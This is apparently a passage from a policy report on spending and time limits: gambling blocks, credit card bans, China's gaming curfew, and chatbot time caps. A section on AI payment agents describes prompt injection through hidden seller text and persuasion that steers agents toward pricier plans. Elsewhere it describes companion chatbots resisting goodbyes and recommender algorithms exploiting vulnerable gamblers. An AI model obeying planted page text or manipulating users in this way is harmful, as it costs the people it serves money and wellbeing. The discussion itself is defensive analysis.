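A gambling block can also miss bank transfers, because they carry no merchant code. In August 2025, a Monzo customer with an active block sent a large sum by bank transfer to a payment firm, which passed it on to gambling companies. The customer complained, but the Financial Ombudsman Service sided with Monzo in *DRN-5960388*, partly because he had deliberately used the payment firm to get round the block.

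Sometimes the seller evades the block, which depends on the merchant's side supplying an honest code. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6189079* describes disguised payments as not uncommon among gambling companies outside the UK. In another of the Service's cases, *DRN-6020219*, a customer's money had gone to payment processors and cryptocurrency merchants. Davidovic (2026), in *BSP Plans Merchant Screening Rules After Online Casino Probe*, reports that investigators in the Philippines linked more than 8,000 merchant accounts to suspected illegal online casinos.

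From 2027, Australia will require banks and payment providers to block payments to illegal gambling sites, according to *ACMA Issues Guidance on Illegal Gambling Payment Blocking* (Mitic, 2026). This protects people who would never switch on a block themselves, but like a block they could switch on, it depends on banks and providers recognising a gambling company that uses another name.

### Britain's credit card ban

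In April 2020 Britain banned gambling companies from accepting credit cards. The ban closes one way to gamble with borrowed money, but it doesn't limit losses. Heavy losers had used credit cards more than most players. SBC News' *NatCen* (2024) reports that credit cards supplied only 5.7% of online deposits in 2018–19, but that 26% of players who had lost more than £5,000 used them.

Gambling companies complied with the ban. A large bank told the regulator that credit card payments under the gambling code had fallen to a very low level, and that its credit card gamblers had not started withdrawing more cash or transferring more money from their cards. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021) also found no sign that the ban had pushed people to unlicensed sites, though people who use such sites seldom report it. The legal duty falls on the gambling companies.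 Card issuers are not legally required to block these payments, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6313516*, but most major issuers do so anyway.

The bank's records are better evidence than the regulator's survey of whether the ban stopped direct credit card payments. The share of gamblers who said they had gambled with a credit card in the past year was 6% in March 2020 and 8% in March 2021. But people could still legally buy lottery tickets in shops with a credit card, and everyone who reported paying directly by card had also bought lottery tickets or scratchcards in person. Between the two surveys, the regulator also changed its questions and began to ask about cash withdrawn on a credit card.

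The ban's effect on borrowing is harder to establish. The Gambling Commission asked 131 people who had gambled with credit cards before the ban how they now paid. Because of the ban, 49% had switched to their own money and 15% to other kinds of borrowing. Nobody said the ban had made them give up gambling.

In interviews, some people described moving money from a credit card to a current account before betting with it. "I just present it differently to the provider," one man said. Another had started putting his shopping on his credit cards. No bank could detect that as gambling on credit, but putting £300 of groceries on a card frees £300 of wages for betting and leaves the same debt as betting £300 on the card.

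The final evaluation, NatCen's *Evaluation of the Credit Card Ban*, found that people with few or no gambling problems were more likely than those with moderate or severe problems to report borrowing less for gambling. It could not properly separate the effects of the ban from those of the pandemic, since the first national lockdown had begun less than three weeks before the ban.

Australia's ban on credit cards for online gambling began in June 2024, when there was no lockdown that could have confused the results. *Gambling with money you don’t have*, by the research organisation e61 Institute, used bank transactions to measure the ban's effect on sports betting. The study found that gambling spending among affected users fell by about $50 a fortnight and that about a third of them stopped gambling in the first six weeks, according to The Straight's *Credit card ban makes small dent in online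 gambling spend*. The largest declines were among casual gamblers who placed small bets.

The people affected tended to have higher incomes and more cash than other gamblers, so few of them needed credit to bet. The researchers conclude that the hassle of changing payment methods caused the fall. They found no short-term improvement in savings or debt. ClubsNSW (2026), a lobby group for clubs with gaming machines, points out that the study covers only those six weeks. Some of the gamblers who stopped may have come back later.

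In both countries, then, inconvenience mostly put off people who were not very attached to gambling. A hard loss limit, by contrast, stops the heaviest losers without affecting casual players.

### Restricting the money itself

Australia's Cashless Debit Card, which ran from 2016 to 2023 in selected regions, also restricted how some people could spend their welfare benefits. In the first trial areas, the government paid 80% of a person's benefits onto the card, which did not work for gambling, alcohol or cash withdrawals, and the other 20% into an ordinary account. A person receiving $700 a fortnight therefore had $140 they could gamble, unless they found a way around the card's restrictions.

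Some people got around the card's limits, for instance by buying goods with it and exchanging them for cash. In interviews for a government-commissioned evaluation in 2017, nearly half of the participants who had gambled before the trial said they now gambled less. This is weak evidence, because people who depend on the government for their income may tell its interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. Australia's national auditor concluded in 2018 that poor monitoring made it difficult to say whether the card had reduced social harm.

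Opponents objected that the card marked its holder as a welfare recipient at every checkout. In the trial areas it also covered people who had never gambled or drunk to excess, and most cardholders in the first two areas were Aboriginal. A limit that someone else imposes is hard to defend as a way of carrying out the user's own plans.

Macdonald and Morris recommend that New South Wales adapt a version used in Cape York, in far north Queensland, where Indigenous communities have more control. After a trigger such as a child missing school, local commissioners meet the person individually and can order part of the person's benefits onto a restricted card. This answers the complaint about blanket rules and partly answers the one about distant officials. The scheme is still paternalistic, since the person can't refuse an order.

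### App stores and family accounts

An app store handles the payments for many games and companion apps, so it can control purchases that a gambling block doesn't cover. Apple's Ask to Buy sends a child's purchase request to a parent's device, and the payment goes through only if the parent approves. The monthly budget that adults can set in Google Play is only a soft limit. An adult who wants a hard limit can remove the card from the account and pay only with gift cards. A $20 gift card caps spending at $20 until its owner buys another, which may take only a minute.

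Apple and Google both earn commission on many of these purchases, so they have a greater financial interest in the sale than a bank does. Their controls also don't cover purchases on the seller's own website. In April 2025 a US court ordered Apple to let apps direct customers to outside payment pages, which made those pages easier to find.

### Spending mandates for AI agents

A payment agent is an AI system that buys things on a user's behalf. The user cryptographically signs a spending mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy, typically with a maximum amount, a permitted merchant and an expiry date.

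Suppose a mandate allows $60 at one grocery shop until Friday. The agent submits it with an order, and the payment provider checks the signature, the shop, the date and the price. An order for $75 fails, and so does one placed on Saturday. The signature is computed from the exact contents of the mandate, so changing 60 to 600 makes the signature invalid.

However, a signature does not track earlier purchases. Unless somebody records them, the agent could place ten orders of $60 and each would pass. If the agent can pay through several providers, each sees only part of the spending, so a monthly cap on all spending would need a shared total, like the one in Germany's central file for gambling deposits.

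Two sets of rules for payments by AI agents appeared in September 2025. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, users authorize purchases by signing mandates. If the user is present, they approve the exact basket and price. Otherwise they sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent buys when it finds a matching offer. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

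A payment company can enforce an amount, a merchant and a date without understanding the purchase, but it can't enforce an instruction such as "find me a comfortable hotel". Both protocols mainly establish that a user authorized a payment, which matters when a customer disputes a charge. A bank or digital wallet would have to separately enforce a budget across all of the agent's purchases.

The table compares the main designs on the four conditions for a cap to hold.

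| Design | Counts all accounts and payments | Seller can't influence the amount | User can't lift it at once | Covers close substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank gambling block | No, only one bank's coded payments | Yes, but the seller can disguise a payment | Yes, with a waiting period | All correctly coded gambling, but not games |
| Credit card ban | No, only credit cards | Yes | Yes | Most gambling, but not lottery tickets in shops |
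| Cashless Debit Card | Only the restricted share of benefits | Yes | Yes | Gambling and alcohol |
| Parental approval in an app store | Only that store | Mostly, but the store earns commission | Yes for the child, no for the parent | All apps that use the store's payments |
| Agent mandate | Only with a shared running total | Yes, if the user sets it independently | Only if a new mandate takes time | Yes, if one total covers every merchant |

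### When the seller can influence the agent

An agent has to read the seller's pages to buy anything, and a product description can steer it towards an expensive option. A page can also contain hidden text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user, an attack known as prompt injection.

A mandate limits the damage if the payment provider checks it separately from the agent, because text on a web page then can't raise a $200 limit to $300. But suppose the user wanted a $40 subscription and signed a mandate for $200 to leave some room. If the seller's page leads the agent to choose the $190 plan, every check passes and the user pays $150 more than intended. A human buyer could still refuse the higher price at the checkout, but when an agent is buying, the seller could capture the whole difference between the intended price and the limit. The limit therefore needs to be close to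 what the user means to spend.

Agents also make it easier for sellers to refine their persuasion. A seller can test thousands of versions of a page on a widely used model, and a version that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others. An extra $5 from each of a million users would bring in $5 million without pushing anyone close to their limit.

The agent must not be able to sign a larger mandate for itself. Even asking the user for one carries some risk, because a sales pitch may sound more convincing when it comes from the user's own assistant. A bank could reduce that risk by showing the merchant, the amount and the month's total on its own screen, without the agent's summary. This would help less if the company selling the product also ran the agent, since it could influence the user's decision long before that screen appeared.

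A waiting period gives a gambler's urge time to pass, but an agent that reads the same misleading page a day later will probably place the same order. The delay is useful only if the user looks at the order in the meantime.

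## Time limits on games, feeds and chatbots

Most feeds and many chatbots do not charge by use, so a cap on them has to limit time. By far the largest test is China's restriction on when people under 18 may play online games. Children seem to have played less afterwards, although many got around the rule. Researchers have not found that it improved their grades or health.

### China's gaming curfew

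From November 2019, online game companies in China could not let anyone under 18 play for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and had to shut minors out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which lowered the legal maximum in a week without public holidays from 10.5 hours to three.

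Players register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. Under the 2019 rule, each company counted playing time separately, so a child who had used up 90 minutes with one company could apparently start again with another, much as Swedish gamblers could move to a second casino. The 2021 rule prevented this without a shared record of playing time. It limits play to the same hour at every company, 8 to 9 p.m., so having accounts at five companies doesn't give a child more time.

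A child can get around both versions by logging in as an adult, such as a grandparent, who has no limit. The rules don't cover offline games. Some players also reach foreign versions of games by changing their app store region or using a VPN, which hides their location.

### Seven billion hours of play, but no ages

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) uses records from Unity, a company whose software many studios use to build games and track players, to look for the effect of the 2019 rule. The records cover about seven billion hours of play in China during the 11 weeks before the rule began and the 11 weeks after. The researchers counted a player's week as heavy if the person played for more than four hours a day on six days.

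Heavy weeks rose from 0.77% to 0.88% of the total, so the odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high after the rule. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would be meaningful, so they interpreted this as no real change. Over the same weeks, heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden. The researchers concluded that the most plausible explanation was that the policy was ineffective.

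The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because Unity's records contain no ages. The Chinese games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors also accounted for 6.4% of heavy weeks in Unity's records, and the rule had stopped all of those weeks, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, and the odds would have been 0.94 times what they were before. Even a completely successful rule would have appeared to have a negligible effect, and a modest rise in adults' gaming could have hidden it. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule began, so minors may have had a larger share earlier, but complete success would have halved the odds only if minors had accounted for about half of all heavy play.

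Zendle and colleagues also followed 10,000 players who were active in every one of the 22 weeks, including some who later appeared to be abroad and may have been using a VPN, and again found no fall. When they repeated the main comparison around the stricter rule of September 2021, heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%. Neither check can distinguish minors from adults.

The sample also overrepresents small studios. Tencent says it enforces the rules, but thousands of small companies may never have checked players' ages, and some heavy players may have switched from the big companies' games to theirs. The study is good evidence that the rule did not transform Chinese gaming as a whole, but it provides only weak evidence about the rule's effect on children.

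### What children reported after 2021

Surveys can ask about age but depend on what people admit. *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed schoolchildren three months after the stricter rule began and identified 430 who had previously played for at least two hours a day. Of these, 14% said they now used a relative's identity and 3% said they rented an account. The researchers counted the other 85% as complying.

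Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that two hours a day was already over the 2019 limit, so the whole sample had been breaking the earlier rule. If so, ordinary players probably complied more often than these 430 children. But when children who evaded one limit report that they obey the next, their reports are also doubtful.

The researchers replied in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) with results from a broader group of 2,715 children, whose average age was just under 11. They reported that 93.6% complied and average playing time fell from 60 minutes a day to 44.

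Those two results are hard to reconcile. Playing 44 minutes a day adds up to about five hours a week, but the law allowed only three. Zhou and colleagues note that the children may have counted offline games, which would make some of the extra play legal. If they did not, evasion must have been more common than the compliance figure suggests.

### Less gaming, but no better grades

Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, made a better comparison using a national household survey from 2020 and 2022. The survey included people aged 16 and 17, whom the rule covered, and people aged 18 and 19, whom it did not. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the older group from the change in the younger group. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the result is the effect of the rule.

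An earlier draft by Wang gives these estimates for high school students:

| Outcome | Level before the rule | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Played any online games | 58% | Down 10 to 11 percentage points |
| Played daily | 24% | Down 8 to 9 points |
| Time online per day | 259 minutes | Down about 56 minutes |
| Watching short videos | | No clear change |
| Time spent studying | | No clear change |
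| Rank in class or year | | No clear change |
| Sleep | | About 3 minutes less |

The survey did not record how long students played, and the fall in time online looks too large for gaming alone to explain. Only 58% of these students played, so if all 56 minutes came from gaming, players would have had to cut back by an average of more than an hour and a half a day. The size of the fall is less reliable than its direction, because the pandemic was still disrupting daily life during both rounds of the survey and people are poor at estimating their own screen time.

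Wang also examined a practice college-entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took in January 2022. Students who had turned 18 during the term had been free of the restriction for part of it, while slightly younger classmates had not. Wang compared the two groups and found no robust effect on scores. The published paper describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete" and reports some signs of lower mental well-being, though the evidence on health is limited.

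These findings conflict less with the Unity study than they seem to. If minors account for around 6% of playing time, a tenth of them could stop playing without noticeably changing the national total. The surveys cover all the games a child plays, including those from the large companies that check identities most strictly.

The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reports that a government-run industry body declared gaming addiction among minors "basically resolved" because more than 75% of young gamers now played for less than three hours a week. According to figures in Wang's draft, the share was already 68% before the stricter rule. The 75% figure also means that about a quarter of young gamers were still playing for longer than the law allowed, at least if they were playing online.

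Researchers disagree about what children did instead of gaming. In the 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of heavy gamers said they watched short videos when they wanted to play and could not. But the question did not ask whether they watched more than before, and the household survey found no shift to short videos. A separate paper by Wang, *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, found that use moved from games to social media and e-books, but it relies on estimated downloads and revenue for iPhone apps, which cover users of every age. Some children probably switched from games to short videos or social media, but nobody has shown how many.

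Reports that Wang cites suggest that about a third of minors evaded the login check by using a parent's account. In the household survey, the rule cut time online by about 89 minutes a day in families of four or fewer and had no clear effect in larger ones. Children in larger families may have more adult identities to borrow, though these families may also differ in how closely parents supervise.

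### Limits that adults set on their own phones

The best evidence on time limits is a 2020 experiment in which Allcott and colleagues gave US adults a tool to set daily limits on their own phone apps. The tool closed an app once it reached its limit, and any new limit took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with a group without the tool, and the effect did not fade.

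This evidence is stronger than most research on gambling limits because the researchers avoided the selection problem by comparing everyone who received the tool with everyone who did not. Software on the phone also recorded usage time. But participants had volunteered for a study of phone use and had help setting their limits.

The limits removed less than half of the use that participants would apparently have preferred to avoid. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of social media use. They based that estimate partly on the results of paying another group $2.50 for each hour of use they cut over three weeks. That group's social media use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and was still 12 minutes a day lower six weeks after the payments ended. A temporary limit might also have some benefit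 after it ends, because people get out of the habit.

The tool's estimated effect on well-being was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The paid group, which cut back much further, improved by 0.09, mainly because people could concentrate better. Even giving up a platform completely has only a small effect. In a later trial, reported in 2025 and cited by Allcott and colleagues, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. A cap that removes a sixth of someone's social media use is therefore unlikely to improve their mood much, which makes the lack of visible health gains in China less surprising.

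### TikTok's one-hour prompt

In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Teenagers who reached it could enter a passcode and continue. In an October 2024 complaint, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that TikTok's own tests showed average use among teenagers falling from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. The attorney general also alleges that the company judged the tool by whether it improved public trust in TikTok. TikTok responded that the complaint quoted its documents misleadingly.

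If the figures are right, the prompt reduced use by 1.4%, and the average teenager spent 47 minutes on the app after the supposed limit. The tool that Allcott and colleagues tested cut use by about 15 times as many minutes. The comparison is rough because that tool's users were adult volunteers, but the designs also differed. The adults had chosen their own limits and usually could not lift them immediately.

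Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms to prompt users to set limits, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can adjust or turn off. Few people look for the tool, and a default solves that problem. But Kentucky's figures suggest that a default achieves little if users can dismiss it in a few seconds.

The two-hour daily limit in TikTok's settlement with Alabama is slightly above the average use cited in Kentucky's complaint, so it would mostly affect teenagers who use the app more than average.

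### Reminders and hard stops for chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots have so far mostly required reminders. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the first of these laws. New York requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, shown at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California's SB 243 requires a similar notice for minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

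Other measures go further. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones by August 2026. The table compares the main approaches to limiting time.

| Measure | Who it covers | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | Reminder every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
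| California's SB 243 | Minors | Reminder every three hours | In force since January 2026 |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | All users | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | Published in December 2025 |
| CHATBOT Act, US Senate | Children under 13 | Time limits through a family account | Introduced in April 2026 |
| Character.AI's own limit | Under-18s | Hard stop after two hours a day, then less | Ended in November 2025 |
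| GUARD Act, US Senate | Minors | No access to AI companions | Passed committee in April 2026 |

A three-hour reminder misses a lot of heavy use. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends more than 17 hours a week on it and may never see the reminder. A two-hour daily limit would stop the teenager every evening.

Fraser and colleagues consider the notices worthwhile because they cost little and may help some users. But people can know that a chatbot is not human and still feel attached to it, so reminding them may change nothing. A suggestion to take a break doesn't end the conversation, and the farewell experiments showed that some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking.

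ITIF opposes compulsory reminders. It argues that most people ignore warnings, and that chatbot companies should decide for themselves whether to send reminders, as streaming services do when they ask whether anyone is still watching. If most people do ignore warnings, that is as much a reason to replace reminders with hard stops as to drop them.

Hard time limits on chatbots have barely been tested. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit as the date approached, to ease them off the service. The limit lasted less than four weeks, and nobody appears to have published a study of how teenagers responded.

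A chatbot company could learn much more by randomly assigning willing users to a reminder or a hard stop at the same point. The useful measures would be their total time across all apps, their sleep, and whether they wanted to keep the limit afterwards.

### What a minute measures

The most basic objection to these limits is that time is a poor measure of harm. *Internet Gaming Addiction in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, explains that clinicians define gaming disorder by loss of control and serious disruption to a person's life, not by hours alone. Someone training for a tournament may play longer than someone whose gaming is ruining their schoolwork.

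*How much gaming is too much?*, a 2024 study of players' psychological distress, found that symptoms increased roughly in proportion to time spent playing. But up to 26 hours a week, almost nine times what China allows, did not appear problematic for most players. Because symptoms increased steadily, there is no obvious place to set a cap. The increase also doesn't show that gaming causes the distress, since unhappy people may play more. The researchers thought collective limits like China's might do more harm than good, and preferred rules that families adapt to the individual.

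The effect of a minute's use varies even more with chatbots. A student can usefully spend three hours with one revising for an exam. But if a chatbot encourages someone who is thinking about suicide to go through with it, even one minute could be disastrous, and no daily limit can prevent that.

However, Fraser and colleagues argue that many of the risks develop gradually, as a user comes to depend on the chatbot or as it reinforces false beliefs over many conversations. Less contact should slow that process but would not necessarily stop it, because an hour every evening still adds up to 365 hours a year. Fraser and colleagues want companies to have a general duty of care to users, which could cover what happens during that hour.

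Time limits make most sense when the problem is what people would otherwise be doing with that time. A teenager who chats for an hour at 2 a.m. loses an hour of sleep, whether the conversation is good or bad, so closing a service overnight requires fewer assumptions than choosing the right daily total. Phone restrictions in schools follow the same reasoning. Allcott and colleagues report that at least 37 US states had them by May 2026, and cite several studies in which such restrictions improved students' well-being or results. One possible reason for the contrast with China's curfew is that students who put away their phones in class have a lesson to turn to, while nothing in particular replaces the game at home.

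Another answer is to limit companionship and leave other uses alone. That is easier with an app that offers only companions than with a general assistant, where a conversation can move from algebra to loneliness. This distinction already causes problems in existing laws. According to Fraser and colleagues, California exempts only chatbots that people use solely for purposes such as productivity, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT. New York exempts chatbots that companies design and market primarily for such purposes, which leaves ChatGPT's position unclear. A limit on companionship alone would also require the company to classify each conversation, and the company would have a reason to classify doubtful ones as other uses, such as homework.

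When users choose their own limits, no regulator has to decide how many minutes are too many. The adults in the phone experiment could set a tight limit on Instagram and none on their browser. Children are a harder case because, as Allcott and colleagues note, they may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them.

### Cutting off someone in distress

A hard stop could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. ITIF cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and points out that a chatbot is available when friends, parents and therapists are not. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that more than a million ChatGPT conversations a week involve suicidal thoughts or intent. A daily limit for every user would cut off some of those conversations.

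The closest evidence comes from changes to the chatbots themselves. When OpenAI and the companion app Replika made their systems less emotional, users protested and some described a sense of loss. Fraser and colleagues count this as a harm in itself. They still consider the danger of sudden loss less acute for chatbots than for social media, because young people would keep access to safer versions and fewer of them so far depend on chatbots than on social media. They advise companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with plenty of notice.

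They were writing about age restrictions. A daily limit is milder in one way, because the companion is available again the next morning. But someone strongly attached to it would face a small separation every evening, possibly at the loneliest time of day. A warning 15 minutes before the end would at least let the user finish the conversation.

A limit could also direct the user to other help. OpenAI's safety measures, as Fraser and colleagues describe them, include moving a severely distressed user to a less emotional model and alerting the parents of a child in danger. A time limit could close the companion character but leave a plain assistant available to provide crisis contacts. OpenAI admits it cannot yet reliably recognize distress, so a basic route to help should stay open to everyone after the limit is reached.

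Giving anyone in distress more time with the companion would be riskier. A lonely teenager would soon learn that mentioning self-harm keeps the conversation going. The company would also get more usage from its most vulnerable customers.

### Who should set the limit

ITIF also objects that government time limits override parents, require companies to check ages, and are likely to face free speech lawsuits under the First Amendment in the United States. It adds that children can evade the limits by opening extra accounts or using someone else's. In China, many minors did get past a check against official identity records, and a chatbot that accepts whatever birthday a child types in would be much easier to get past. But most Chinese children apparently did not evade the rule, and a limit that many people evade can still reduce use among the rest.

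ITIF prefers tools that let parents set their own limits. It also proposes a "child flag" that parents would switch on once when setting up a phone and that apps would then check. The flag would protect privacy better than asking every user for identification, but it would not help children whose parents never switch it on. A default limit that parents can lift would cover those children and still leave the final decision to the family. Meta's settlement with the US states takes that approach.

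Common limits also leave teenagers with less to miss than limits that each family sets alone, if everyone has to stop at the same time. A teenager whose parents impose a strict limit may miss conversations that all their friends are having, and Allcott and colleagues note that some people stay on social media mainly because others do. In China, according to Wang's draft, the fixed hour seems to have brought players together, because friends knew exactly when they could all be online.

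The phone may be the best place to count minutes because it can add up time across every app, so a child can't get more time by switching from a capped feed to an uncapped one. This would resemble Germany's shared total for gambling deposits, but without a central record of what each person does. The phone would still miss time on a second device, and it could not easily distinguish homework from companionship within the same chatbot. Apple and Google already offer such limits, but users can currently override them immediately, as Allcott and colleagues point out.

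## How sellers and their algorithms respond

Most of the limits described so far applied to products that stayed much the same afterwards. A Multix terminal in Norway did not change its games when a player got close to the monthly cap. Modern betting apps and chatbots can change at three levels. The company can redesign the product or its prices, a ranking or promotion algorithm can reallocate its offers, and a conversational model can change what it says to the user.

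Suppose a gambler keeps reaching a monthly loss cap of 700 euros. The gambling company could launch a second brand with its own cap, though this might take months. Its promotion algorithm could start sending bonus offers on the first of the month, when the cap resets. Within seconds of the last losing bet, its chat assistant could explain how to request a higher limit.

### Redesigning the product and its prices

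AI makes it easier to create new things to bet on. ACMA reports that Australian betting companies use it to generate odds for more and more events within a match. *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), a report for the Massachusetts gambling regulator, gives two examples from companies' marketing. The data company Sportradar says its systems can create about 1,500 betting opportunities per tennis match, and a game developer advertises new slot games "in minutes".

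A loss cap on the whole account automatically covers new games. If a cap applies only to listed products, a company that can build a game in an afternoon can move much faster than a regulator that has to define it. The cap may then not meet the condition that a limit must cover close substitutes. This is an inference, since neither report describes a company launching a product to get around a cap.

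Prices matter most when a cap limits time rather than money. Someone who bets €1 every five seconds loses about €29 an hour on a game that keeps 4% of stakes, and €72 an hour on one that keeps 10%. With a loss cap of €700 a month, the company can't take more than €700 from either game. With a time cap of ten hours a month, it takes €288 from the first game and €720 from the second, so it has a reason to offer the second. Likewise, if a cap cuts a user's time on a feed from three hours to two, the platform can show just as many ads by raising the rate from 20 an hour to 30. These changes would satisfy all four conditions for a cap to hold but undo some of its benefit.

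The documented company responses are less inventive. Some British operators relabelled looser limits as "deposit limits", which affected the condition on the amount. The growth in Dutch accounts weakened the condition that a limit must count all of a person's accounts, though nobody has shown that companies encouraged that growth.

### Algorithms that choose the offer

Tabcorp, Australia's second-largest online betting company, uses AI tools to fill its app with new offers for each customer every day, based on their behaviour and interests and the time of year. Sportsbet, which has close to half the market, says it wants to personalize the app at every login. ACMA took these examples from public statements made before the end of 2025 and notes that some companies are reluctant to disclose how they use AI.

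Ghaharian and colleagues interviewed eight experts in gambling and AI in two focus groups. The participants described models that predict how much a customer will spend on the next visit, estimate how strongly the customer responds to a bonus, and suggest how much to deposit. One said the aim was to find "the sweet spot of deposit value that keeps the player depositing". Eight people are too few to show how common these methods are, but several participants had built or run such systems.

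An algorithm that can find the most profitable deposit to suggest could do the same for limits. In the bet365 trial, large numbers in a menu led customers to choose higher limits, and every customer saw the same menu. A learning system could vary the numbers for each person. This threatens the condition that the seller must not influence the amount, although Britain's ban on suggested amounts blocks the most direct way to influence it.

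Well-timed offers also threaten the condition that users can't lift a limit in the moment. If bonuses work best just as a higher limit takes effect, an algorithm trained on revenue may learn to offer them then. Both threats are inferred, since the sources document personalized offers and deposit prompts but don't measure how such systems treat customers who are close to a limit.

An algorithm can exploit vulnerable people without anyone intending it. Suppose customers who make four deposits in one night respond unusually well to free bets. A model trained to increase revenue will send them more free bets, even if its data contain nothing labelled "addiction". Ghaharian and colleagues borrow the term "inadvertent algorithmic exploitation" for this. Participants in their study disagreed about whether the European Union's AI Act, which bans some harmful manipulation, would prohibit such marketing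 or treat it as a moderate risk.

### Does a cap remove the reward?

A loss cap arguably works better against a system that learns than against one that doesn't. Once a customer reaches the cap, neither bonus messages nor an account manager's calls earn anything, so an algorithm that learns from revenue stops sending the messages, while a fixed mailing list would keep sending them. The regulator doesn't need to know which customers are addicted for this to work.

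The argument assumes that the cap counts everything the algorithm is rewarded for. If each of a company's brands has a separate cap, the shadow price gives the algorithm a reason to steer capped customers to a sister brand. If the algorithm is rewarded for time in the app, a spending cap does not reduce that time. If it is rewarded for return visits, a daily time cap still leaves it a reason to bring the user back the next day.

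Even under a complete cap, the seller still has an incentive to increase spending up to the limit. Its algorithm may therefore focus on heavy gamblers early in the month, then on light gamblers once the heavy ones have reached the cap.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same engagement optimizer with and without a hard user budget, so the argument remains untested. The closest is *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (2025), which used Alibaba shopping data to train recommenders that learn users' preferences and time budgets together. A highly relevant item can take too long to evaluate, so the recommender has to choose a set of items that fits the time budget. Under tight budgets, these systems outperformed simpler ones that don't plan ahead. The result suggests that a recommender can learn a user's limit roughly and make the most of the time within it. But the budget was the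 shopper's own available time, and the experiment was not designed to test whether a cap protects users.

A simulation in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) shows why a hard limit could change what a recommender learns. Each simulated user starts a session with 200 units of time. Each item uses four units, but an appealing item returns some of them. If no time were returned, a user would get through 50 items. With an average of one unit returned per item, the user would get through about 67, so the recommender can gain by showing content that keeps people from leaving. Under a hard cap, no time would be returned. The recommender could still choose which 50 items to show, but it could no longer gain by lengthening the session.

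Some researchers already describe how a company might keep people just short of their natural stopping point. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator meant to help reduce addiction to short videos. Its conclusion adds that platforms could also use it for growth, by finding when similar videos start to tire people and scheduling content so that they keep coming back without burning out.

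Researchers could also run the missing experiment in a simulator, without putting real users at risk. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a short-video platform to predict whether a particular user would like, share or dislike an item, then used its predictions to train a recommender. Researchers could train two recommenders on identical groups of simulated users and give only one group a budget. They would have to add a rule for when people stop watching, since the simulator predicts only reactions to individual items. They would also need to add a second, uncapped service, because if users couldn't switch to one, the cap would look more effective than it is.

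### The same models as a safeguard

Gambling companies also use AI to look for customers in trouble. Tabcorp uses AI to choose its daily offers and a separate system, made by the Danish company Mindway AI, to identify customers at risk. According to ACMA, such systems can monitor play continuously, encourage a customer to take a break or temporarily block high-stakes games. AI can also help detect people who open several accounts, which is necessary for a limit to cover all their losses. Spain's gambling regulator is developing a system that would monitor more than 60 indicators across all licensed companies.

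*The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) points out that a universal limit either disrupts people who don't need it or is so high that many people who do need it never reach it. Targeting could solve this problem by using a detection system to impose a much lower limit on people at risk and leave everyone else alone.

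That works only if the system identifies the right people. Mindway AI says its software detects at least 87% of the cases that human experts would identify. But a detection rate is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 customers are at risk. A system that finds 87% of them catches 435 and misses 65. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other customers, that adds 950 people, and fewer than a third of the customers it flags are at risk.

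Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. If one customer in ten has a gambling problem, a system that flags nobody is 90% accurate. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues argue that buyers cannot compare the companies' claims because there is no shared test. In the Massachusetts report, a separate review of 68 studies found that payment patterns, such as the number and size of deposits, were the best-supported warning signs. The review left out many commercial systems because too little about them was disclosed. Even a good model usually has no data on a customer's income, so it can't distinguish someone for whom losing €500 is an inconvenience from someone who needed the money for rent.

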